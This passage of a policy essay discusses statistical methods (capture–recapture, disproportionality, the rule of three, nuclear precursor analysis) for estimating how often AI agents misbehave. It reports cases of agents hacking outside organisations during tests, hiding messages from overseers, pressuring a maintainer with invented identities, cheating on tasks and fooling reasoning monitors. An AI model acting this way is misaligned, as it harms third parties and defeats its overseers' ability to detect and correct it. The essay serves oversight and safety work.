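Medicine has the most evidence on how likely incidents are to be reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects of drugs, and calculated how many of those side effects had reached the official reporting schemes. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Correcting a count gives very different results across that range, because each report represents about 17 side effects at 94%, but fewer than 6 at 82% and 50 at 98%.

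Doctors did not reliably report even serious side effects. In five studies of general practice, the median unreported share was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious side effects.

Hospitals also run their own internal reporting systems. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) tested these systems with a method that an AI body could copy. Investigators took a random sample of 780 patients from the nearly one million people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and doctors then read 420 cases in full and identified 302 events in which care had harmed the patient. The investigators asked each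 hospital whether its reporting system contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

The true share of events reported may be somewhat higher than 14%, because the questions came two years after the events and some hospitals may have been reluctant to hand over sensitive files. Administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Ranking dangers by the number of reports would therefore have put falls far above catheters. In an AI company, an agent that deletes a database is like a fall, which staff would probably report. Agents that leave notes for each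 other on a package server are more like a catheter infection, since staff may see this every week without thinking of it as an incident.

A follow-up published in 2025 traced 266 harm events from October 2018 and found that 49% were absent from the hospitals' systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The investigators could not tell whether another 16% were there. The newer study also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance systems, so it does not show that staff became better at reporting.

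The central body's own work can also change the probability that an incident is reported. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and think about reporting. If the body trains staff at one AI developer in reporting, that developer will probably send in more reports and look more dangerous than its rivals.

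Collisions between aircraft and wildlife resemble minor AI incidents in that most do no damage. At the FAA's request, the wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer studied the reports in its national strike database and estimated what share of all strikes were reported there. ISHN's *Planes v. wildlife* gives his estimate as 47% for 2009 to 2013, up from 42% for the previous five years. That increase alone would have raised the number of reports by 12%. Wei and Heim cite the same study for a reporting rate of 91% among commercial aircraft. The two rates may describe different groups of strikes, and anyone who uses one has to know which group it covers, since 100 reports imply about 213 strikes at 47% and 110 at 91%.

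In Dolbeer's data, reported strikes rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013 (AIN, 2015). Strikes that damaged the aircraft rose from 340 to a peak of 764 in 2000, then fell to 605. An airline has to repair a damaged engine whether or not anyone cares about reporting, so the damage figures probably reflect real events more closely than the total does, which makes them a useful check on the trend. Dolbeer concluded that voluntary reporting was good enough to track national trends. An incomplete system can be good enough for this if somebody measures how incomplete it is.

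NASA cautions that ASRS reports are not a representative sample, so their counts can't be treated as rates. The reports can show an analyst how crews misread a clearance, but not how often. HHS OIG gives a similar warning about hospitals, and 10 of the 34 administrators it interviewed mentioned that their own data were hard to interpret because a rise in one type of report could mean more events or better reporting.

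### Capture–recapture: using two incomplete lists

When two sources record incidents separately, researchers can estimate the total number of incidents the way biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff at a developer report 40 escapes in a quarter, automated monitors flag 30, and 12 escapes are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 30 escapes that the monitors caught, or 40%. If they report 40% of all escapes, their 40 reports imply a total of 100:

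total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different escapes, which leaves an estimated 42 that nobody recorded. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 matches. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 65 to 130 for the total number of escapes.

Anonymity can badly distort the estimate, because de-identification removes the details, such as the hour and the server, that an analyst needs to match a staff report to a monitor's flag. If she recognises only six of the 12 matches, the formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200, and the body reports twice as many escapes as there were. Analysts therefore have to match the reports before de-identification. When an anonymous report gives too little detail to match, the analyst can ask for more through the mailbox, or publish two estimates, one that counts the report as a match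 and one that doesn't.

Capture–recapture also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other, which will often be false at an AI company. If staff learn of escapes from the monitor's alerts, too many incidents will appear on both lists. With 24 matches instead of 12, the estimate drops to 50, although the true number of escapes is the same. If staff don't report escapes the monitor has already logged, there will be too few matches and the estimate will be too high.

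A more serious weakness is that some incidents, such as those in which agents hide their messages in folder names, may have no chance of appearing on either list. If there were 100 escapes of that kind on top of the 100 in the example, the estimate would still be 100. So it's usually safer to read the result as a minimum, unless there are signs that staff leave reporting to the monitors or that analysts are missing matches.

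A third list helps to reveal these problems, because the analyst can compare the totals estimated from different pairs of lists. Outsiders could supply one. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), for example, includes incidents that developers disclosed and others that independent researchers found. But matching its entries to confidential reports can be hard. In one entry, the research laboratory Transluce found signs that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link them to the company. An analyst with a confidential report from OpenAI about those dates might not be able to tell whether it described the same attempts.

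The wildlife data provide a rough test of the method. Wei and Heim report that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. So for every 100 strikes in the database, air traffic staff reported 14, other sources reported 93, and both reported 7. The formula gives 93 × 14 ÷ 7 = 186 strikes in all, so the database would hold about 54% of them. This rough estimate is much closer to 47% than to 91%. Pilots who hit a bird may well tell the control tower, which would increase the overlap and make 54% too high.

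### Disproportionality: using reports without run counts

Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes a side effect. They can still check whether that side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about the drug. A body that collects AI incident reports could do the same for model families, for example to investigate whether one family is unusually prone to concealing its actions.

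| Reports about | Concealment | Everything else | Total | Concealment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model family | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| All other families | 30 | 570 | 600 | 5% |

The ratio of the two shares is 20% ÷ 5% = 4. The 95% interval is roughly 2.4 to 6.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

With this method, under-reporting can cancel out. If people report only a quarter of the incidents involving this family, but that fraction is the same for every kind of incident, concealment still makes up 20% of the reports. The method fails when people report some kinds of incident more readily than others, and publicity is an obvious cause. After newspapers described how OpenAI's agents had hidden their messages on a German wiki, anyone working with OpenAI's models had a reason to look for hidden messages and report them. People working with other models had less reason,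 so the ratio for OpenAI would have risen even if every model behaved alike.

The ratio can also change because of reports unrelated to concealment. Suppose the developer of this family fixes a fault that caused 60 of the 80 other reports. Concealment now accounts for 20 of the remaining 40 reports, or 50%, and the ratio rises from 4 to 10, which makes the models look much worse even though the fix made them safer.

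A high ratio also doesn't mean that a family conceals more often per run. If this family and all the others had each completed 10 million runs, there would be 2 reports of concealment per million runs for this family and 3 per million for the rest. Concealment would make up a large share of this family's reports because it had so few reports of anything else. A ratio of 4 is a good reason to ask the developer for its concealment cases and run counts, but publishing a ranking of families by this ratio would mislead readers.

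### What happened in 141,006 runs

A rate calculated from a full search of a company's logs avoids much of this trouble because it does not depend on anybody choosing to report. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, in which the models broke into three outside organisations. The incidents covered six runs, and in four of these the models attacked the same organisation. The news site Lebanon24, summarising an article sponsored by a security company, instead wrote that a laboratory had disclosed only six incidents in 141,006 evaluations.

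Either the six bad runs or the three incidents can be used to calculate a rate, as long as the rate is labeled correctly. Statisticians commonly use the Poisson distribution to show how far chance could have moved the rate. It gives the probability of each possible count when every run has the same small, independent chance of going wrong. If the expected number of bad runs were 2.2, six or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 13.1, six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 2.2 and 13.1 by 141,006 gives a 95% interval for the rate of bad runs. For the three incidents, the limits to divide are 0.6 and 8.8.

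| Counting | Number | Per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that attacked a real organisation | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incidents | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |

Both intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. In the four runs that hit the same organisation, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, so the same name misled the model each time. All three incidents also happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose machines had internet access when Anthropic thought they did not. If incidents are counted by cause, these three could be a single record, which is too few for a useful interval.

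In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that its first review had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts and had missed a set that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search therefore found three of the four incidents now known. That suggests a detection probability of 75%, but with only four incidents the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

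Anthropic then ran a wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic ran both searches and relied on AI readers in each, so both could have missed the same incidents. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It found that they would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

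The wider search also shows how much the estimated rate depends on the choice of exposure. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million, a rate thousands of times lower than three in 141,006. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from work in which no one had told the model to attack anything, not because the company's models became safer between the two searches. At the other extreme, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The rate for all runs and the rate for runs in which the model faces a real temptation measure different things, and a developer choosing which to publish has an obvious incentive to choose the smaller.

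Results from company logs still leave out incidents on someone else's computers. For example, Anthropic's figures do not include an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. According to the Associated Press, the model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. Victims can't be relied on to report the missing incidents. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations from its first review, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

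### Adding the uncertainties together

An interval that accounts only for chance can make a poor estimate look precise. The invented developer from the start had 10 reports in 100,000 runs, and the Poisson limits for that count are 4.8 and 18.4. If the central body knew that staff reported exactly 25% of incidents, the estimated rate would be 4 per 10,000 runs, with an interval from 1.9 to 7.4.

In practice the body might know only that the probability of reporting is between 15% and 40%. Combining the lowest count with the highest reporting probability gives 1.2 per 10,000, and the highest count with the lowest probability gives 12.3. These limits are deliberately cautious, since both errors would have to be large and shift the estimate in the same direction, but the upper one is about ten times the lower.

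More reports would reduce only part of this uncertainty. With 1,000 reports, chance would add an error of about 6% in either direction, but uncertainty about the reporting probability would still leave the highest plausible rate 2.7 times the lowest. Once it has hundreds of reports, the body should therefore focus on measuring that probability rather than collecting more reports of the same kind.

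*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes reporting systems as passive monitoring, meaning that the agency waits for information to arrive. In the hospital study, HHS OIG instead reviewed patient records and compared the harm it found with what staff had reported, which gave an estimate of how much went unreported. An AI body could ask auditors to do the same with a developer's logs, but a simple random sample of that size would be far too small. Care harmed about 27% of the hospital patients, so 780 records were enough to find hundreds of events. At 4 incidents per 10,000 runs, 780 runs would contain 0.3 incidents on average, and finding 300 would take about 750,000 runs.

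A better plan is to let software flag suspicious runs and sample those more heavily. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software flags 10,000 of a developer's million runs. Auditors read 2,000 of the flagged runs and find 60 incidents, which implies 300 among all the flagged runs. They also read 5,000 of the 990,000 runs that the software passed and find one incident, which implies about 198 more. If the developer had reported 100 incidents from those million runs, it would have reported about 20% of the roughly 500 that occurred. The estimate for the passed runs is very uncertain because it rests on a single incident. Its Poisson interval runs from about 5 to 1,100 incidents, so most of the auditors' extra time should go to reading more of the passed runs.

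### The exposure data to demand

Auditors can't do any of this unless developers hand over the right denominators. The capture–recapture formula needs no run counts, but it needs the time and place of each event so that analysts can match the lists. Disproportionality needs only the reports, until someone wants to know whether the suspicious family is worse per run. A rate needs exposure from the outset. Each developer should supply the following every month:

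- The number of runs, separately for each model version and for training, testing, internal use and public products. Without this split, growth in safe routine work would hide a rise in escapes during tests.
- The amount of activity in those runs, in hours and in actions. Lebanon24 cites a security company's research in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in response to some 132,000 requests, so a rate per request would be nearly ten times a rate per command. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.
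- The number of runs with a route out, such as internet access or stored passwords, and the number with a task that the agent could not complete within its limits.
- The number of runs in each test environment, so that analysts can see when many failures come from one badly built test.
- The share of runs that each monitor covered, the date of any change to a monitor, and its score on planted incidents. A new monitor can double the number of detected incidents overnight.
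- How long the company keeps its logs. TechRadar notes that companies typically keep them for 90 days and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there. A few days later, the Australians might have had nothing left to check.

Companies will object that run counts reveal their plans. Rounding the counts would address most of this objection and barely affect the estimates, since a 20% error in a run count matters little when the reporting probability could be off by a factor of two. The central body can also publish rates for the whole industry without printing any developer's total. It should still require monthly counts rather than a yearly total, because a company that doubles its testing in November would otherwise appear to have a sudden rise in its incident rate.

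### Reading the public tallies

No central body receives such data yet, so journalists and politicians have had to rely on public tallies, which differ widely. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. The security company Manifold Security listed 59 cases, from July 2025 to September 2026, of agents taking harmful actions their operators had not intended. The TechRadar article put the figure above 80. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with British government funding, had recorded more than 1,600 by the end of July 2026. All of these counts are far below the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating.

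Entries in the OECD's AI incident monitor do not all count the same thing. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry, but it covers the more than 300 incidents that the Observatory recorded in July. The monitor has also classed job cuts at Barclays, a British bank, as an AI incident because the bank's use of AI contributed to them. Adding up entries would therefore give more than 300 cases of misbehaving software the same weight as one redundancy programme.

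The Observatory describes its method more carefully than the other public tallies do. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected almost 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI along with some sign of trouble and included a screenshot or a shared chat. A language model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger model scored those out of nine for evidence of scheming (secretly pursuing goals that the user or developer does not share) or related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. Merging duplicates and removing experiments left 698 incidents for the five months to 12 March 2026.

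Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9 times, over that period. More posting about AI could produce such a rise, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with the number of posts that had passed the first filter, which grew 1.7 times, and with general complaints about AI, which grew 1.3 times. The comparison makes it unlikely that more posting alone explains the rise, but it doesn't measure exposure. The researchers accept that wider use of agents or better evidence in the posts could explain part of the increase. If agents had done three times as many tasks and users had become 1.6 times as likely to post a convincing screenshot, incidents would have risen 4.8 times with no change in the rate per task. Both multipliers are hypothetical, but they are plausible for a period in which coding agents were spreading quickly.

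The total also depends heavily on the scoring threshold. The researchers counted anything that scored at least five, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly five, so a threshold of six would have left 182. Two human experts who scored a test set of 52 posts agreed well but not perfectly (0.70, where 1 is complete agreement), so many incidents near the threshold could have been either counted or excluded. These uncertainties matter less for the trend, provided that the scoring stayed the same throughout.

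The more recent jump is harder to interpret. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the July figure was nearly twice June's. It also explained that the Observatory counts an incident only if someone notices it, realises that it matters and posts about it on X, and that software developers posted most of the cases. The break-in at Hugging Face was in the news in July, so a developer whose agent ignored an instruction that month was probably more inclined to tell people. The Observatory believes its figures understate the problem. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show whether incidents became more common between June and July.

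Delay distorts lists of company disclosures in another way. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first harmful act to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The ledger had 59 entries on 30 October, and a typical incident that began after 21 August would not yet have been among them. A graph of those incidents by month would therefore fall in the autumn even if incidents were just as frequent. The true median delay is also longer than 70 days, since the calculation leaves out undisclosed incidents. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, which rules out a reliable comparison between model families.

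A central body can roughly estimate the probability that an incident is reported to it by checking its files against public lists. If it found reports of 20 of Manifold's 59 incidents, for example, it would know that it had received reports of about a third of the incidents that had become public. Companies have more reason to report an event that outsiders already know about, so the body would probably have received reports of a smaller share of the incidents that never became public.

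## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from lesser incidents

Reliable rates for minor incidents would not establish how likely a disaster is. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, so a central body cannot estimate the likelihood by counting past ones. It can instead reason from how long the world has gone without one, or from lesser incidents that might have grown into one.

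### The rule of three

If every run has the same small chance p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of n runs in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance falls below 5%, the clean record counts as fairly strong evidence against such a high p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no event, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n.

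Anthropic's wider search of its logs covered about 481 million transcripts and found no catastrophe. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 3 in 481 million, or about one catastrophe in 160 million transcripts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the industry produces 10 billion such transcripts over the next few years. At that rate, there would be about 62 catastrophes. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, but the absence of catastrophes in the logs doesn't alone rule it out.

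The chance of a future catastrophe depends on the number of trials to come as well as the number already completed. After n trials without a catastrophe, someone who began by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely would put the chance of at least one in the next m trials at m/(n + m + 1). That is about half if there are as many future trials as past ones, and 91% if there are ten times as many. The starting assumption is far too pessimistic, since it treats a catastrophe in every second trial as no less plausible than one in a billion. But the formula does show how quickly a clean record loses its value when activity is growing.

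The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. Most of Anthropic's transcripts came from routine work, and a weak model's failure to cause a disaster is little evidence that a strong model would not cause one. The 141,006 hacking-test runs in Anthropic's first review are a better sample of dangerous conditions. Applying the rule to those runs alone gives a limit of about one in 47,000.

Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives later estimates of the expected rate of severe core damage in American reactors: 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, and 1.6 per 10,000 for 1980 and 1981. A fleet of 100 reactors would have had to run for 13 years without such an accident to show that the rate was below the first figure, and for nearly 190 years to show that it was below the second.

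### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

In 1978 a committee reviewing the first big study of reactor risk advised the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, to analyse lesser events as they happened. The Three Mile Island accident occurred in March 1979, and that summer the agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. An accident sequence is a chain of failures that ends in damage to the reactor core, and a precursor is a lesser event that forms part of such a chain.

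The programme's first report covered about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. One occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and let pressure out of the reactor's cooling system. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and that time part of the core melted.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method, which has changed in detail since 1979 but not in outline:

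1. **Collect.** The law requires plants to report failures of safety equipment and departures from their licence. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", because the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe.
2. **Screen.** A national laboratory checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency pump. About 85% drop out.
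3. **Calculate.** An analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant, enters whatever failed as failed, leaves everything else at its usual reliability, and works out how likely core damage was.
4. **Compare.** An event with a probability of at least one in a million usually counts as a precursor. At one in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at one in 1,000 a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress.
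5. **Review.** A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on any precursor.
6. **Add up.** The agency sums the probabilities and divides by the number of reactor-years.

The third step is central to the method, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works. A reactor loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is away for repair. The other generator fails to start 5% of the time. If it fails, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but the pump also fails 5% of the time. If both fail, the crew has a 20% chance of not restoring power soon enough. Core damage requires all three failures, so its probability was 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The core was not damaged, but the event is still recorded as an important precursor. With both generators available, the probability would have been one in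 40,000.

In a similar real case in February 1996, a storm shorted out a transformer at Catawba 2, and the reactor lost outside power. A breaker on one of the emergency generators failed to close, and the operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to close it. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at two in 1,000.

Sometimes equipment is broken but isn't needed during that time. The analyst then estimates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Most precursors are of this kind. They correspond roughly to hazards in AI, such as a test environment with a route to the internet that no agent has found yet.

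The NRC finds few precursors each year. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), it received 165 reports in 2024, of which 24 remained after screening and nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk.

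Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, warned the NRC's commissioners that the sum can count some risk twice, and that it leaves out events below the threshold and hazards that the models did not then cover, such as fires. The staff therefore used the sum mainly to follow trends. From 1993 to 2004, it agreed with the plants' own risk models to within an order of magnitude, which is about as close as anyone should expect.

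### Davis-Besse in 2002

The most serious precursor of the past 30 years caused no accident. In early 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid from a leak had eaten nearly through the six-inch steel lid of the reactor vessel, according to Electricity Forum's *Possible Ohio nuclear disaster could've been worst in U.S. history, paper reports*. The NRC later tested similar materials in a laboratory and concluded that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months. The reactor stayed shut for about two years.

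If the lid had burst, pumps would have had to collect the escaping water and send it back to the core. Debris could have clogged the sump that supplied those pumps, and the high-pressure pumps had a design fault. Reyes explains that these problems, combined with the state of the lid, made the event a significant precursor. The agency estimated that it raised the chance of core damage by six in 1,000. Averaged over the 100 or so reactors then running in the country, that added about six in 100,000 to the risk per reactor that year.

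An AI body could score faults together, as the NRC's precursor analysts do. They ask what else was broken at the time, whereas a separate NRC process rates each failing by a plant's operator on its own. Someone rating OpenAI's shared credential, flawed package server and impossible tasks separately would probably have called each one minor.

The final analysis came out in March 2005, three years after the discovery. That delay was tolerable for a reactor, which runs for decades, but an AI developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

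Estimates of past risk can also rise when old problems are discovered late. Half of the broken-equipment precursors that the NRC found between 1997 and 2004 had started before 1997, some when the plant was built. Each one raised the estimated risk for years that the agency had already reported on. Searches of AI logs will probably also find old incidents late, as Anthropic's second search did when it found one from January 2026. A central body should say in advance that its past estimates are likely to rise.

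### The same sum for AI

The figures below are invented. They describe one year in which a central body received three reports serious enough to analyse.

| Precursor | Chance that it would have become a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet and goes no further | 0.001 |
| Agents take over a server and break into another company | 0.01 |
| An agent files a real form with a public authority | 0.0001 |
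| Sum | 0.0111, or about 1.1% |

The sum approximates the chance that at least one of the three incidents would have ended in catastrophe if the year were rerun from the moment each one happened. The approximation works when the probabilities are small. The exact answer here is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.9999, which also rounds to 1.1%.

If staff reported only a quarter of such events, the body should multiply its estimate by four, to 4.4%. That assumes the unreported events were as dangerous as the reported ones. If a break-in at another company always comes to light, because the victim complains, only the two smaller entries need multiplying and the total is about 1.4%. If companies hide their worst events and report only a tenth of them, the total is above 10%. The body therefore needs a reporting probability for each level of severity, because a single figure could make the estimate too high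 or too low.

Nine-tenths of the sum comes from the 0.01 for the break-in, which analysts would have to estimate by multiplying several guesses. Suppose the agents had a 20% chance of finding access to something that matters, a 25% chance of using it to cause great damage, and a 20% chance of going unnoticed long enough to finish. The product is 0.01. If each guess were three times too high, the true figure would be about 0.0004, and if each were three times too low, it would be 0.27.

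Replaying the event could narrow that range. It would also help answer METR's question of whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, which is nearly the quantity in the table. A developer that had saved the models and the test environment could restart them from the moment of the escape, inside a sealed copy of the network, and see what they did. If none of 1,000 replays led to a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the chance at no more than 0.3%. That limit would hold only if the agents behaved in the copy as they would outside, and models may behave differently if they suspect a simulation.

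### Where the method strains

Nuclear analysts agree that they are trying to prevent core damage, a physical state that engineers can define and that occurs well before anybody outside the plant is hurt. The first version of the programme needed only two sets of event trees, one for each American reactor design, covering four ways an accident could start. There is no agreed list of ways an AI catastrophe could start. It might begin with agents that copy themselves beyond their operator's reach, with a stolen model in the hands of terrorists, or with a failure nobody has described. A body that wanted to use the method for AI would first have to choose an end state as definite as core damage.

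Even a mature list has gaps. Reyes reports that about 26% of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 involved a starting event or type of failure that the plant's risk model did not explicitly include, although the industry had decades of engineering behind its models. Sattison usefully treats an event that analysts cannot place in the model as a sign that the model may be inadequate. In AI, analysts would be unable to place most events for some years, and the body should publish how many it could not place.

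Categories for AI incidents also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A diesel generator that failed 5% of the time last year will probably fail about 5% of the time next year, but AI systems change much faster. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a December 2026 comparison by the security company Gray Swan of how often models cheat on a task to get a higher score. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A failure probability estimated from one model may therefore be wrong by a factor of about 80 for another on sale in the same month.

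The multiplication in the third step is sound only if the analyst has allowed for single causes that can defeat several barriers at once. The NRC's models include such common causes, and some of its worst cases involved them. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, a design fault dating from the plant's construction could have disabled all the auxiliary pumps that feed water to the steam generators. Common causes are normal with AI agents because, unlike a stuck valve, an agent that has got past one control is likely to try the others, and a thousand copies may try them together. An analyst who multiplies separate failure rates for three controls will therefore usually underestimate the risk.

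Finally, AI incident reports are much poorer. Nobody stations inspectors at AI developers. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* observed that in the cases disclosed by early August 2026, companies and testers took at least several days, and sometimes months, to notice what their agents were doing.

The exercise can still be useful, because ranking events is easier than putting a number on them and most of these problems affect every event in a similar way. An analyst may have little idea whether to assign the break-in 0.01 or 0.001 and still be confident that it should get a higher number than the stray form. When the NRC's analysts lack data, they have a written procedure for asking experts, which Reyes describes as simplified to fit their schedule. An AI body would depend on such a procedure for nearly everything, so it should record each expert's estimate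 separately. The spread between the estimates would be a fair first measure of the uncertainty.

### Heinrich's triangle

One shortcut is to assume a fixed ratio between small accidents and large ones instead of analyzing accident sequences. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed such a ratio in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers have since drawn this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the minor accidents at the base would reduce deaths in proportion.

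If Heinrich's ratio held for AI, a body that counted 3,000 harmless escapes could expect ten serious ones. But later critics could not find the records behind his figures, and other data gave different ratios. A 1969 study by Frank Bird, based on 1.75 million accident reports, found ten minor injuries and 600 incidents with no injury or damage for each serious injury. Heinrich was also describing groups of similar accidents, but people who use his triangle often pool everything a company records.

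Pooling fails because minor and fatal accidents can have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The company's injury rate had been improving, and an independent panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, concluded that BP had wrongly taken this as a sign that the plant itself was safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, but the explosion came from an overfilled tower and faulty instruments.

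The NRC's figures support this. Between 1993 and 2004 the least serious precursors, those between one in a million and one in 100,000, became more frequent, while those between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 became less frequent. The total number of precursors showed no significant trend. The increase among the least serious came partly from wider screening, which added 20 precursors, and partly from the blackout of August 2003.

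In AI, the most common incidents are probably agents misreading an instruction or running a careless command. A disaster seems more likely to come from agents that hide what they are doing, or from many agents working together. Better instructions could halve the common incidents without reducing the kinds more likely to lead to disaster. Ratios of minor to serious incidents might still be useful within a single cause. If a body had 300 reports of agents looking for passwords outside their task, including 30 in which they used one and three in which they used one on another company's systems, it would have some grounds for expecting similar proportions in the next 300, at least for the same models in similar settings.

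### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The closest thing to a working precursor analysis for AI is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR published it in May, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR studied a narrower end state than catastrophe, a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether agents inside the four companies could have started one between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and how hard it would have been to shut down. It did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

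Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, which are mainly evidence about motive. METR scored each case on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, which is what it did to avoid being caught. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to stop or detect the behaviour. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within their task, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved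 both overreach and deception, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs.

METR also marked the incidents that came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would have required. That is the same idea as the NRC's threshold, though METR attached no probability to it.

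The list is a collection of examples and cannot show how often incidents occur. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models, so counts by company would mostly reflect how much Anthropic discloses. Only two came privately from the companies, even though all four companies were sharing confidential material at the time. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, placed each incident within its tier, and seven of the incidents it graded were its own. METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases.

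Capability tests supplied most of the evidence on means. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as success was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

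| Question | What incidents contributed | What other evidence contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Could agents do it? | Little beyond examples | Benchmarks, open-ended challenges, companies' accounts of how staff use agents |
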